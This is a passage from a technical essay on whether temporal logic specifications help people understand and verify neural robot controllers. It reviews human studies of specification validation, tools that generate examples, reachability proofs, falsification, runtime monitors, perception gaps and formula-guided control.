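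Most errors were of the more dangerous kind, in which participants accepted a specification that allowed the blue team to lose. They misjudged such specifications more often than not, though they were usually right about valid ones. Siu and colleagues suggest that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. Someone who read the pedestrian formula this way would picture a car that slows down in time, see that it satisfies the formula, and approve a rule that also lets the car hit the pedestrian.

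People who were more familiar with formal methods tended to score higher, but the rank correlation was modest, at 0.28. The 13 participants who rated themselves as familiar were very confident in their answers, and about equally so whether they were right or wrong. Thirteen people are too few to rule out a moderate difference, so this finding needs replication. The other participants were slightly more confident when they were right, but the difference was too small to be useful.

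### Producing examples before answering

Hurley and colleagues tried to improve people's judgement with active learning, in which students do something with the material instead of only reading it. They recruited 55 people for a similar game, in which a robot must reach a goal within 30 steps without coming next to a red player. Each participant judged ten specifications as valid or invalid.

A control group only read the specifications. The other participants had to draw trajectories to support their answers: three that satisfied the specification and won for "valid", or one that satisfied it and lost for "invalid". One of these groups received no feedback on its trajectories. For another, a program checked each trajectory and rejected any that broke the specification.

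| Group | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Reading only | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Trajectories without feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Trajectories with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

Overall accuracy was 65 per cent, with a standard deviation of 15 points. Drawing trajectories took about twice as long, and the differences in accuracy were not significant. But the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit, since the researchers excluded eight people who had given up, which left about 15 in each group. The gap between the control and feedback groups was 5 points, with a standard error of about 5.5, so the data are compatible with anything from no benefit to a gain of 10 points or more.

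The increase from 45 per cent in the earlier study to 65 per cent isn't evidence of progress. Participants chose from three answers in the earlier study and two in the later one, so the expected score from guessing rose from 33 to 50 per cent. The games and specifications also differed, and the later specifications were longer, with 43 to 97 symbols. Hurley and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between valid and invalid specifications, so they did not reproduce the bias towards "valid".

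In the group without feedback, 34 per cent of the trajectories broke the specification they were meant to satisfy. Some missed a time limit by one step, some ignored part of the specification, and some were too short to mean anything. These participants had trouble with single trajectories, before they had to consider all the possible ones. In the group with feedback, the program rejected 108 of 506 trajectories, or 21 per cent.

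Drawing correct trajectories didn't always lead to correct answers. Correct answers came with trajectories that satisfied the specification more often than wrong answers did when the specification was valid, but less often when it was invalid. This is probably because winning trajectories were easy to find even when the specification also allowed losing ones, so a participant could draw three winning examples and wrongly conclude that all the others would win too. Some people who correctly answered "invalid" had drawn a losing trajectory that broke the specification, which doesn't show that the specification is invalid. One participant took a better approach by imagining that the robot was trying to get caught.

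### Typical misreadings

These experiments measured how often people failed, but not which operators they misunderstood. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied misunderstandings of LTL by questioning students and researchers in four rounds. They asked participants to put formulas into English, to write formulas for English sentences, and to decide whether a given sequence of states satisfied a formula. The idea came from a research talk on robot planning, where neither the speaker nor the audience noticed a mistake in the introduction to LTL.

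A common mistake is to read an "always" into a formula that doesn't have one. The formula $p\rightarrow b$, "if a pedestrian is in the road, the car brakes", applies only to the first moment of a run. If the pedestrian steps out a second later, the formula doesn't require the car to brake. Most people would mean $\mathbf{G}(p\rightarrow b)$, which applies at every moment. When participants wrote formulas, their most frequent error was leaving out the "always".

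Students also misread "until". In LTL, "the car stays stopped until the pedestrian has crossed" requires the pedestrian to cross eventually and the car to stay stopped up to then. About half of the 57 students in the second round thought the formula could be true even if the second event never happened. Others thought the car has to start moving once the pedestrian has crossed, although the formula lets it stay stopped. Ordinary English encourages this second mistake. In *Eventually, Understanding*, a talk on this line of research, Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2026) compare a robot that won't leave its dock until its battery is full with a motor that is always on until the robot reaches its destination. People naturally assume from the second description that the motor then switches off.

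Even researchers made mistakes with "eventually". Asked to write that a red light is on in exactly one state, some wrote the formula on the left instead of the one on the right:

$$\mathbf{F}(r\wedge\mathbf{X}\,\mathbf{G}\,\neg r)\qquad\qquad(\neg r)\;\mathbf{U}\;(r\wedge\mathbf{X}\,\mathbf{G}\,\neg r)$$

Here $r$ means that the light is on, and $\mathbf{X}$ means "in the next state". The formula on the left requires the light to be on at some moment and off forever after. A light that flashes five times and then stays off satisfies this formula, because the light is never on again after the fifth flash. The people who wrote the left formula seem to have assumed that "eventually" refers to the first time the light comes on. The formula on the right rules out the earlier flashes.

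Participants were better at reading formulas than at writing them. Nearly all students understood that "next" constrains only the next state, and no one in the later rounds thought "on in the next state" implies "off now". The table adds results from a follow-up by Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, which also covered a version of LTL for runs that end.

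| Group | Wrong descriptions of formulas | Wrong formulas written |
|---|---|---|
| Logic students, 2021 | 23% | 47% |
| Logic students, 2022 | 24% | 47% |
| Researchers who knew LTL | 15% | 28% |
| Beginners who had read a textbook | 48% | 66% |
| The same class after a lecture | 39% | 63% |
| Researchers at a specialist symposium (mostly runs that end) | 20% | 34% |

The questions differed between groups, so small differences between rows mean little. The scores for descriptions may also overstate understanding, because a person can translate the symbol for "until" as "until" and still misunderstand what the formula requires. Greenman and colleagues added the questions about sequences of states partly to catch such cases.

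### How far the evidence reaches

A reasonable objection is that validation is the hardest task for a reader, who has to consider every run that a formula allows. People do better with single runs. In the follow-up study, deciding whether a sequence satisfied a formula was the easiest kind of question for every group. Siu and colleagues also reanalysed the comparable answers from the 2022 study and found higher accuracy than in their own experiment, although the 2022 participants had some training and only two possible answers.

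Despite the low scores, an engineer who wants to know why a monitor rejected a particular drive may still find a formula very helpful. But if a developer offers a formula as a reason to trust a controller, people need to notice what the formula wrongly permits. Siu and colleagues argue that robot operators are more likely to check a set of rules than to compare many individual runs with them.

Most participants in the validation experiments were also novices who had only one session. Hurley and colleagues acknowledge that active learning often takes a semester or more to show strong effects, and that someone who validates real robots would probably not be a complete beginner. In one university class, 92 per cent of the answers to the LTL questionnaire were correct after a lecture, which is evidence that teaching can work. But that questionnaire tested reading, writing and single sequences,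 so it doesn't show that the students could validate a specification. Experienced researchers also made errors, which suggests that training reduces misreadings without removing them. Many people who will have to use robots will have had no such training.

Another fair objection is that neither experiment included a neural network for comparison. People given a page of network weights would presumably only be able to guess, so formulas could be much easier to understand than networks and still be too hard to validate. But "interpretable" normally implies more than being easier to read than a list of weights. It would be more useful to show one group the formula, another group recordings of the controller at work, and a third group both, then ask everyone whether the controller could ever lose the game. If people who saw only the recordings answered as accurately as people who saw only the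 formula, there would be little reason to give people formulas to read.

An advantage of formulas is that a computer can check them without relying on a person to interpret them. Once an engineer asks whether the robot's formula allows it to hit the obstacle, a program can search for a run that satisfies the formula and hits the obstacle. In both games, a computer could also have checked the winning condition. The researchers used this condition to stand for wishes that are hard to write down, such as watching out for nearby cyclists, and a person still has to think of the right question to check those.

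### Tools that supply examples

Since people find single runs easier than formulas, several tools are meant to turn a formula into examples. Hurley and colleagues propose showing people edge cases, which are runs that satisfy the specification but may violate the user's intention. A program could generate them by searching for varied runs that satisfy the specification by a very small margin.

The pedestrian formula shows a weakness in this idea. A car that hits the pedestrian and then stops in time can get the same margin as a car that stops safely in front of her. A search for small margins would find cars that slow to just under 1 metre per second, whether or not they hit anyone. The search might still produce a collision by chance, because the formula doesn't forbid one. The variety of the examples may therefore matter more than their margins.

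*Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (Reimann, Bray and colleagues, 2024) describes STL Debugger, a browser tool that already generates examples. Given a formula and a recorded signal, the tool shows whether the signal satisfies the formula and by what margin. It can also generate a signal that satisfies the formula, or one that satisfies an old version of the formula but not the new one. The researchers used it while writing formulas for dangerous situations on motorways. In one generated example, two vehicles counted as being in danger although they were too far apart to affect each other, so the researchers changed their definition of danger.

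The researchers found this real mistake with the tool, but their evidence is their own experience as people who know logic well. Hurley and colleagues tested something close to the tool's checking function by giving one group automatic feedback on whether its trajectories satisfied the specification. That group did not do significantly better. They didn't test generated examples, which could help more because the user doesn't have to think of them.

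Other work explains the result for a single run. In *Computer Says No*, Wickström (2025) discusses Quickstrom, a tool for testing web applications. When a formula is false, the user may receive only the word "false" and a record of the run, and then has to compare the record with the formula by eye. Wickström argues for readable error messages instead.

Fionda, Ielo and Ricca (2026) compute two kinds of explanation in *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces*. Suppose a formula requires the car to brake at some point, and the car brakes at steps 3 and 5. The first kind lists events that are enough to guarantee the result, such as braking at step 3. The second kind lists events that would have to change to reverse the result, here the braking at both steps. The researchers tested the method on records of real processes. Such explanations could help an engineer understand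 why one drive passed or failed, but they don't show what other drives the formula would allow.

Prasad and colleagues' talk describes a tool that was tested on people. The tool, PICK, starts with several candidate formulas for the same sentence, for instance from a language model. For "the red light is on in exactly one state", two candidates are

$$r\wedge\mathbf{F}\,\mathbf{G}\,\neg r\qquad\text{and}\qquad(\neg r)\;\mathbf{U}\;(r\wedge\mathbf{X}\,\mathbf{G}\,\neg r)$$

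The program looks for a sequence that satisfies one formula but not the other. For example, a light that is off, then on once, then off for good satisfies only the second. The user never has to read a formula. They say whether the sequence matches what they want, and the program repeats the process until at most one candidate formula is left.

The participants knew essentially nothing about LTL. They classified a median of 13 sequences when there were nine candidates, 10 when there were seven and 8 when there were three. These figures measure effort, not how often people ended up with the right formula. Still, the method suits learned formulas well, because several formulas often fit the same demonstrations. It would help less with the robot's missing obstacle, because if every candidate leaves the obstacle out, the program would show a run that hits it only by chance.

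### Translation into and out of plain language

Developers can also use language models to translate between formulas and English, which could help considerably because people make most of their mistakes when writing formulas. But *A Tree-Shaped Tableau for Checking the Satisfiability of Signal Temporal Logic* warns that these models make errors and need accurate human supervision. So the user still has to decide whether the formula is right.

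*Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) tries to make this decision possible for people without training. The language model writes a short explanation with each formula, matching parts of the original requirement to parts of the formula. The paper also discusses a program that draws a formula as a timeline. The explanation could be misleading if the same model writes both it and the formula. A model that left out the "always" in the braking rule might still explain the formula as "whenever a pedestrian is in the road, the car brakes", because that is what the user asked for. The user would then approve the wrong formula because its explanation matched the request.

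A translation by fixed rules avoids this danger but can be hard to read. In *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic*, Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2025) use such rules to write questions for an online tutor. Their program turns $\mathbf{F}(n\rightarrow\mathbf{G}\,z)$ into "Eventually, globally, z holds is necessary for n holds", which they admit is confusing. By April 2025, about 254 people had answered 2,261 of the tutor's multiple-choice questions, 23 per cent of them incorrectly. The most common mistake was again to assume an "always" that wasn't in the formula.

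Better wording may not be enough. The English text in Siu and colleagues' experiment kept the structure of each formula and explained every symbol, yet participants were no more accurate with it. A translation can help people who don't know the notation, but they still have to work out which unwanted runs the sentence allows. Siu and colleagues suggest showing example runs alongside each specification, or asking people which of several specifications is valid instead of whether a single one is. They also suggest learning from how auditors and lawyers train to find cases that break the rules. Hurley and colleagues propose testing people with this training directly, since they may be better than logic experts at spotting a bad specification.

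## Whether a formula explains the network trained to satisfy it

Someone who understands a formula perfectly may still know little about the controller. In most methods that use formulas, a neural network chooses the actions, and the formula only describes what engineers trained it to achieve. An engineer who offers the formula as an explanation of the network's behaviour relies on three premises:

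1. The network satisfies the formula wherever people will use it.
2. The quantities in the formula, such as the distance to a pedestrian, match what the system's sensors deliver.
3. Whatever the formula leaves open doesn't matter to the user.

If all three are true, a person who understands the formula knows everything that matters to her about the network's behaviour, but she still doesn't know how the network computes its actions.

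### Proving that the network satisfies the formula

A proof has to cover the network and the machine together, because each action changes what the network observes next. Most methods compute reachable sets. They start with all the permitted starting states, calculate a set containing every action the network could take and then a set containing every state that could follow, and repeat this for each time step. If none of the state sets includes an unsafe state, no run from the permitted starting states can become unsafe in the period covered.

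The verifier's sets usually have to be larger than the true ones, and the excess can grow. Suppose a car starts between 10 and 20 metres from a stop line, and its network makes it cover half the remaining distance every second. The car never crosses the line. A simple verifier might treat the car's distance from the line and its movement in the next second as independent. The movement is between 5 and 10 metres, so the verifier calculates that the next distance is between 0 and 15, when the true range is 5 to 10. One second later, the verifier's range is −7.5 to 15, so it can no longer prove that the car hasn't crossed the line.

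In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) reduce this error by preserving such relationships between quantities from one time step to the next and by splitting difficult cases into smaller ones. They report significant improvements over earlier methods, but write that the best solvers do not yet handle the network sizes and dynamics of real autonomous systems.

Reachable sets are best suited to requirements such as "reach A and avoid B". Manganaris and colleagues describe a 2023 method that extends them to STL. The method builds a network that maps each starting state to the satisfaction margin of the resulting run, then uses standard verification tools to look for a negative margin. Tumova and colleagues note that STL verification is undecidable in general, so no method can settle every case.

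These proofs also cover only a limited period. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of an automated drug delivery system, explains that the errors compound until guarantees for an unlimited time cannot be obtained. A barrier function can give such a guarantee. It assigns each state a number, which is negative inside a safe region, and satisfies conditions that ensure a system starting in the region never leaves it. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) presents a way to check barrier functions that are neural networks, and reports that the method handles significantly larger networks than tools based on logic solvers. But a barrier function proves only that the system stays in a region, not that a robot visits A and then C.

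The controllers in this research are small by current standards. According to *From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026), they generally have several fully connected layers. Manganaris and colleagues report that set-based methods have succeeded mostly in small simulations of simple vehicles, quadrotors and simplified cars, and that many tools accept only shallow or moderately deep networks. Researchers have begun to extend reachability analysis to transformers, but a VLA policy with billions of parameters is far too large for these tools.

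Every such proof also depends on a model of the machine and its surroundings. Tumova and colleagues point out that perfect models do not exist in practice. For example, a proof based on a model of a car braking on a dry road doesn't apply on ice.

### Searching for a violation

Falsification is the search for a run that breaks the formula. Let $\mathcal{M}(x_0,u)$ be the simulated run that begins in state $x_0$ with outside inputs $u$, such as the pedestrian's movements, and let $\rho_\varphi$ be the satisfaction margin of formula $\varphi$. The search looks for $x_0$ and $u$ with

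$$\rho_\varphi\big(\mathcal{M}(x_0,u)\big)<0$$

The margin can guide the search for a run that breaks the formula, since a good place to look is near a run that barely satisfies it. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) explains that researchers often use heuristic search rather than gradients because the margin is generally neither smooth nor convex as a function of the inputs.

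Falsification works with networks of any size because it only requires running them. A single violation in a realistic simulator shows that the network doesn't always satisfy the formula. If the search finds none, violations may still exist. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) notes that industry widely uses sampling because it scales, although it gives no formal guarantee.

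Random sampling at least gives a statistical bound. If a fraction $p$ of runs break the formula, the probability that $n$ random runs all satisfy it is $(1-p)^n$, which falls below 5 per cent when $p$ exceeds about $3/n$. After 3,000 runs without a violation, an engineer can therefore be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about one run in 1,000 breaks the formula. At that rate, a car that meets 20 pedestrians a day could still break it about once every 50 days. The bound applies on the road only if situations occur there in the same proportions as in the simulation. A heuristic search may find more violations, but it doesn't provide this bound, because it doesn't choose its runs at random.

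### Monitoring during a run

A monitor evaluates the formula while the system is running. It needs no model of the machine, and the size of the network hardly matters. But it checks only the current run up to that moment, so it can't establish in advance that the network will satisfy the formula.

The monitor's verdict may also come too late. The earlier pedestrian formula gives the car 3 seconds to slow down once it is within 10 metres of the pedestrian. If the car keeps going at 10 metres per second, the monitor can't report a violation until the 3 seconds are over, when the car has travelled 30 metres. Predictive monitors forecast the rest of the run to give an earlier warning, but the warning is reliable only if the forecast is accurate.

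In their survey, Manganaris and colleagues report that monitors already work on real one-armed and two-armed robots, but these monitors check for known types of failure or unusual behaviour. They leave precise logical specifications for such complex robots to future research. So the largest policies can be monitored, but usually not against a formula.

### Who measures the distance to the pedestrian

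In a simulator, a program can read the pedestrian's position from memory, but a car with only cameras has no stored position to read. If the car's policy turns images directly into steering and braking, the distance $d$ in the formula may not correspond to anything inside the network. To evaluate the formula, engineers have to add a component that estimates $d$ from the images, usually another neural network.

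Engineers can allow for small errors in the distance estimate by raising the formula's threshold. If the estimate is never wrong by more than 2 metres, it is below 12 whenever the true distance is below 10, so a car that satisfies the formula with a threshold of 12 on the estimates also satisfies the original on the true distances. But this doesn't help if the component misses the pedestrian altogether. If it reports a default distance of 100 metres, the formula requires nothing of the car and the satisfaction margin is at least 90, so a monitor would report that the car comfortably satisfies the formula even if it is hitting the pedestrian.

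The formula then describes a relationship between the outputs of two opaque networks. Like a decision tree that uses the detector's distances, it can't show why the detector missed the pedestrian. Even if the detector is perfect, the formula doesn't show whether the policy responds to her or to the brake lights of the car ahead. To find out, an engineer would have to change one cue while holding the other fixed, or alter the policy's internal features as in the clamping experiments.

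Cameras also make proofs harder. Verification requires knowing which images could appear in each state, and no exact formula gives this. Researchers therefore replace the camera with a surrogate, a simpler model they can analyse. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) explains that surrogates based on geometry work well for structured tasks such as runway landing or lane keeping, but poorly in unstructured surroundings. Other surrogates are networks that generate images from the state and a few extra variables for details the state leaves out.

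*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) combines proof with falsification. It divides the starting states into cells. In each cell, it first samples many starting states and extra variables, and simulates each sample through the surrogate, the controller and the equations of motion. This step takes little computation and finds most of the failing runs in the experiments. Reachability analysis then checks the remaining cells. *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025) still requires greyscale images of fairly low resolution and an image generator with only a few extra variables. Whatever the method, a proof covers only the images that the surrogate can produce, so it doesn't cover a pedestrian in a dark coat at dusk if the surrogate never produces one.

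Hoxha, Schön and colleagues (2026) address the problem for monitors in *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations*. Their monitor estimates satisfaction margins from images, and they tested it on a benchmark with pedestrians at a crossroads. They use conformal calibration, which in its usual form measures the monitor's errors on separate runs with known answers and calculates from them how much to subtract from later estimates. This gives a lower bound on the margin that holds with a chosen probability, such as 95 per cent. One calibration covers a whole family of formulas about the past.

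One of the two designs compared estimates only the current quantities and keeps a record of them, and it gave tighter bounds for formulas that look back a short way. The other estimates the margins of the temporal parts directly, and its bounds were up to four times tighter for formulas that look back further. This supports the premise that a formula's quantities match the sensor data, because the engineer gets an error rate along with the estimate. The usual guarantee assumes that new scenes come from the same distribution as the calibration runs, so it wouldn't cover a monitor calibrated in summer and used in snow.

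### What the formula leaves open

Suppose a household robot has to satisfy this formula, where $c$ means that it is at its charging station and time is in minutes:

$$\mathbf{G}\,\mathbf{F}_{[0,60]}\,c$$

Suppose a formula requires that, at every moment, the robot will be at the station at some point in the next hour. A policy that tidies the house and returns to the station every 50 minutes satisfies the formula on every run, but so does a policy that never leaves the station. Both would pass a check by proof or by monitor.

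The example follows one by Manganaris and colleagues, who note that without a competing objective, the best policy for such a requirement is to stay at the station permanently. They suggest combining the formula with a reward, such as one for collecting and organising objects. That should make the robot more useful, but the formula then describes less of its behaviour. To find out which objects the robot picks up, a reader has to study the reward and the network.

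An engineer could add requirements to the formula, such as visiting each of five rooms every hour. This rules out a robot that never leaves its station, but it still allows 120 orders of visiting the rooms and any speed that meets the deadline. Each addition also gives her more to prove about the network and users more to read. If she continued until the formula fixed the action in every situation, she would have written another copy of the policy.

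Whether a gap matters depends on the user. Someone who only wants to be sure that the battery never runs flat may not care what the robot does between charges. But almost everyone would care about the obstacle missing from Liu and colleagues' robot formula. People who judged specifications for games often overlooked such gaps.

### Formulas that describe trained policies

The formulas considered so far came from designers or from an expert's demonstrations. Researchers can also infer a formula from the trained policy's behaviour. Such a formula describes what the policy does, whether or not the expert would have wanted it.

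PriTL, the tool presented in *Learning Probabilistic Temporal Logic Specifications for Stochastic Systems*, takes one group of desirable policies and one of undesirable policies and looks for a formula that separates them. The researchers represent each policy as a Markov chain, which lists the states and the probabilities of moving between them when the policy is in control. PriTL then tries LTL formulas, starting with the shortest. For each formula $\varphi$, a program calculates the probability that each policy satisfies it. Let $p$ be the lowest of these probabilities among the desirable policies and $n$ the highest among the undesirable ones. If $p$ exceeds $n$ by more than 0.05, PriTL returns

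$$\mathbf{P}_{>(p+n)/2}\,[\varphi]$$

which means that a policy satisfies $\varphi$ with a probability above the midpoint. For example, if every desirable policy avoids holes with a probability of at least 0.9 and no undesirable one does so with more than 0.7, the threshold is 0.8. If no single formula separates the groups, PriTL tries combinations.

The researchers used an 8-by-8 grid that represents a frozen lake with holes $h$ and two campsites, $a$ and $b$. The ice is slippery, so the agent moves in its intended direction only a third of the time. They trained ten desirable policies on a correct task and ten undesirable ones on less precise tasks. Three of the results were as follows:

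| Correct task | Less precise tasks | Learned formula | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach $a$ and always avoid holes | Reach $a$ | $\mathbf{P}_{>0.76}[\mathbf{G}\,\neg h]$ | 1.8 s |
| Reach $a$ and always avoid holes | Reach $a$; or always avoid holes | $\mathbf{P}_{>0.76}[\neg h\;\mathbf{U}\;a]$ | 3.4 s |
| Reach $a$ and $b$ and always avoid holes | Reach only one of them and always avoid holes | $\mathbf{P}_{>0.5}[\mathbf{F}\,a]\wedge\mathbf{P}_{>0.99}[\mathbf{F}\,b]$ | 24.1 s |

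Each formula describes a real difference between the groups but leaves out what they have in common. The top formula leaves out the campsite because both groups go there, and the bottom one leaves out holes because both groups avoid them. The middle formula allows the agent to fall into a hole after reaching the campsite, which the correct task forbids.

In a fourth case, the desirable policies had to reach $a$ and stay there. PriTL returned two formulas that separated the groups equally well, "eventually always at $a$" and "again and again at $a$", although only the first requires the agent to stay.

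Another experiment compared good and poor policies for the task of reaching $a$ and then $b$. From 10 policies, PriTL inferred only that the good ones reach $b$ with a probability above 0.97. From larger samples, it also inferred that they reach $a$ with a probability above 0.94. These formulas are accurate about the policies, but none includes the order of the visits, so a reader who took them for a description of the task would misunderstand the task.

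PriTL strongly supports the premise that the policies satisfy the formula, because the program calculates the probabilities from the complete Markov chain instead of estimating them from samples. But the chains for all 20 policies together had only about 1,000 to 3,000 states, and nobody can write down such a chain for a camera-based policy in a city. The experiment also doesn't test whether the formula matches sensor data, since the grid comes with labels for holes and campsites. The results count against treating such formulas as complete descriptions, because the formulas leave out everything that doesn't distinguish the groups.

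### Asking a policy's records a question

Users can also use a formula to search recorded runs. In the system described in *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025), users choose a start, an end and a constraint from menus, and the system writes a temporal logic formula and finds clips that satisfy it. In the main example, a neural network drives a simulated car on a four-lane highway. A user can ask for clips in which the car starts in lane 1 behind another car, at some point is no longer behind another car, and ends in lane 4.

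In one study, 40 laypeople matched queries with clips or written descriptions after about ten minutes of training. The researchers excluded two who finished unusually fast. Each of the six questions had four answers to choose from. On four of the questions, about 90 per cent of participants were right, and on all six they did significantly better than guessing. Most errors came from confusing "behind" with "in front of" or ignoring the constraint. These scores are much higher than those for judging specifications, but the task was easier, because participants only had to recognise what a query asked for.

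The other study tested whether the clips help people find a fault. The researchers built a car that drove normally until it was in lane 2 directly above another car on the screen, then tried to crash. Thirteen graduate students had to identify the trigger, eight using the query system and five watching clips that an established method had selected as important. Four of the eight and one of the five gave the exact trigger as their final answer. On a scale from 0 to 3, the average score rose from 1.0 to 1.88 in the query group and fell from 2.0 to 1.4 in the other group. The query group improved more, but it also started lower. The groups are too small for a firm conclusion, and one of the researchers sat with every participant.

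This approach helps most with behavior that a formula allows but doesn't specify. The owner of the household robot could ask for clips in which it stays at the charging station throughout, and would quickly discover the policy that never leaves. The clips can't show that a network always satisfies a formula, because they come from a finite set of recordings. One participant hoped to see the car fail to carry out a request, and the experimenter had to explain that the system only returns clips in which the described events happened. The system also doesn't test whether the formula matches the sensor data, since experts chose the predicates and programs compute them from the simulator's exact positions.

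### Formulas that help to choose the actions

Some systems use the formula in every decision. In *Composing Learned Robot Behaviors with Temporal Logic at Runtime*, Zoellner, Manganaris and colleagues (2026) train a diffusion policy on demonstrations of single behaviours, such as pressing a button or closing a drawer. A second network learns to predict the next event after a given sequence of actions. Neither network receives a formula during training. When a user supplies one, a program converts it into an automaton, a diagram of steps that records how much of the formula the robot has completed.

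The policy then proposes several short action sequences, and the controller gives each sequence $A$ the score

$$U(A)=\sum_{q} P(q\mid A)\;\gamma^{\,k(q)}$$

where $P(q\mid A)$ is the predicted probability that the automaton moves to state $q$, $k(q)$ is the number of steps from there to completion, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. States from which the robot can no longer satisfy the formula count as zero. Suppose the robot has picked up a box and only has to pour into the left bowl, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. A sequence with an 80 per cent chance of leading to that event scores $0.8\times1+0.2\times0.9=0.98$. One with a 10 per cent chance scores 0.91, so the controller chooses the other.

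In a simple navigation task, the team trained the networks on 10,000 runs, each to a single goal. The robot then satisfied instructions with up to five goals in all 50 trials of each. On CALVIN, a simulated manipulation benchmark, the robot learned from six hours of human play and satisfied six composite instructions in 94.3 per cent of trials on average. The researchers also added safety constraints that the networks had not learned, such as keeping the gripper open. With an extra step that adjusts the chosen actions, the robot completed the task while respecting the constraint in 92.7 per cent of trials on average, up from 14 per cent without it.

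These results are success rates in particular settings, so they give only limited support to the premise that the system satisfies its formula. Zoellner and colleagues don't guarantee that it will, because the controller looks only one event ahead. The check has to cover the robot's real movements. For single goals in CALVIN, two rival methods in the same tests always planned a sequence of states that satisfied the formula, but the robot often failed when it carried out the actions. The plan might show the light going off without the robot ever pressing the switch.

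The automaton explains single actions to an engineer better than a formula used only in training does. She can see which step the robot is working on, and that the controller chose a sequence because it had the highest score. She can't see why the policy proposed those sequences or why the other network predicted 80 per cent. The formula also doesn't determine how the robot moves between events.

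The team also taught a physical robot arm to pour from a box, using 130 demonstrations. The arm completed three rounds of pouring left and then right in all five trials. The policy worked from camera images, but a separate vision system tracked the box and supplied the labels for the automaton. If that system wrongly reported that the robot had poured, the automaton would move on to the next step, and an engineer reading the automaton's record would believe the bowl was full.
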